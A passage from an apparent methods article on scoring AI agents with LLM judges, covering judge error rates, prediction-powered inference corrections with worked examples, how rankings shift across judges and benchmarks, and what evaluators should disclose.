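Error rates can also change with the kind of criterion. We can calculate J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, from the coding results of Peng and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, J was 0.76 on planning criteria and 0.44 on tool-use criteria. An evaluator who measured error rates on one kind of criterion and applied them to the other would correct the scores wrongly, even for a single agent.

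### A few human grades and many judge scores

For scores such as 0.67, there is no single sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead estimates the judge's average error from a small sample that people have also graded:

estimate = judge's average on all runs + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

Suppose the judge's average score over 104 runs is 0.67. People grade 30 of those runs, chosen at random, and their average is 0.61, compared with the judge's 0.69 on the same runs. The judge's scores are 0.08 too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 104 runs is 0.67 − 0.08 = 0.59. If the standard deviation is 0.23 for the scores and 0.10 for the differences between human and judge scores, the standard error is about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the 30 human grades alone. The correction removes the judge's average bias, and using the judge's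 scores makes the estimate more precise.

PPI++ refines this by giving the judge less weight when it predicts human scores poorly. If the judge is useless, the estimate is the average of the human scores. Arawjo suggests that the method is worthwhile when the squared correlation between human and judge scores is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The evalstats program requires at least 15 human labels.

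Researchers disagree about which approach should be the default. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two schools, one that models the judge's error rates and one that corrects its average error directly. Lee and colleagues prefer the first because it still works when the human-graded sample and the benchmark have different success rates, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Basic PPI becomes biased in that situation. Fiedler prefers PPI++ with separate labels for each model, because those error rates often differ. Fiedler's concern seems more serious for comparing agents, since evaluators can control how they choose the sample but not how the judge's errors vary between agents.

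An evaluator who deliberately labelled extra failures, or extra runs with low judge scores, must weight the labels to represent the whole benchmark. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to a harder case, in which the evaluator uses earlier results to decide which pairs of models people should compare next.

### Rankings under other judges

In the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, switching among the 30 judges moved agents by up to 13 places out of 24. Under one judging method, the rank correlation with people was 0.95 with GPT-5-mini as the judge model and 0.69 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each "agent" was a model on one of six benchmarks, with only 19 to 67 runs, so some agents were close enough for a few verdicts to change their order.

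*GAUGE* (2026) tests agents with simulated users. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, acting as judges, both gave GPT agents the top three places for user satisfaction. A check of task completion put Claude Opus 4.6 first and GPT-5.4 between seventh and ninth. Satisfaction and success differ, but here too judges from different companies differed from the measured outcome in the same way.

Other agent benchmarks have found much more stable rankings:

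- In *ARE-bench* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen judges gave the same verdict 92.8% of the time. Their rankings of seven models had a correlation of 0.964 on one measure, which means that exactly one pair of neighbours swapped places.
- *MM-ToolSandBox* reports correlations of 0.95–0.99 between three judges, with the same agent first each time. However, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8% higher than a Gemini judge did, compared with 1.3% higher for the others.
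- In *VeriWeb* (2025), two OpenAI judges scored four models' work eight times each and always ranked them in the same order.

The size of the gaps probably explains much of the contrast. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that capable judges agreed on which agents were strong and weak but disagreed most about those in the middle. Agreement on rankings can also depend on the criterion. When *FORCE-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same finance responses, their rankings correlated at 0.94 for accuracy on one type of task and about zero for citations on another.

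Repeating one judge doesn't reveal where it disagrees with other judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten chat models ten times at temperature 0. Two judgments of the same comparison differed about 5% of the time, but the top five models were the same every time. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held every time Gemini judged them, but only 8 held under every judge.

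Ayyagari also resampled the questions from one benchmark, Arena-Hard. Six of the nine pairs of neighbours on Gemini's leaderboard were too close to separate with 95% confidence. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number unresolved, because the uncertainty came mainly from the choice of questions.

An evaluator can use several judges without making more calls. Zhu and colleagues rotate five judges through the items, so each scores a fifth of them. In simulations based on MT-Bench, rotation produced a different top model from the full panel 20% of the time, compared with 51% for a single judge chosen at random. These figures measure agreement with the panel, which may itself be wrong. When comparing agents, the same judge should score every agent on a given task, because otherwise one agent could get lenient judges more often.

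A leaderboard should therefore show how often each pair of neighbouring agents swaps places, with separate figures for resampling the tasks, reordering the rubrics and changing the judge. A single pooled percentage would not show which of these caused the swaps. The evaluation needs more tasks if the ranking changes when tasks are resampled, and human grading if it changes with the judge.

### What to disclose

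Someone who wants to check or reproduce a score needs the following:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, provider, temperature or reasoning setting, and dates of the reads |
| Prompt | The full text, the reply format, and any rule for shortening the trace |
| Orderings | Which items the evaluator shuffled, the orders or the seed, and whether every agent had the same ones |
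| Amount of data | Numbers of tasks, runs per task and reads per run |
| Failed calls | The number for each agent, the retry rule, and how missing verdicts affect the score |
| Raw scores | Every score from every read, with the formula that combines them |
| Human validation | How many runs people graded, how the evaluator chose them, whether graders saw the judge's scores, how well people agreed with each other, and the judge's error rates for each agent |
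| Statistics | Whether the score is raw or corrected, by which method, and which sources of variation the interval covers |

Failed judge calls are easy to leave out of a report because they don't appear in an average. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable. When the program forced the judge to use a fixed reply format, at least 99.8% were valid. If an evaluator dropped a quarter of the verdicts without saying so, readers couldn't tell whether the missing ones were mostly about one agent.

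The raw scores are the most important thing to publish, because other people can use them to recalculate the intervals, try different weights and look for tasks where the reads differ. Publishing the traces too would let them run a different judge.

The headline result can still be short. For the invented agents above, with five reads per run, we might write that A scored 0.68 and B 0.65 on 104 tasks, with one run per task. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.07, and A scored higher in 94% of resamples and under two of three judges.
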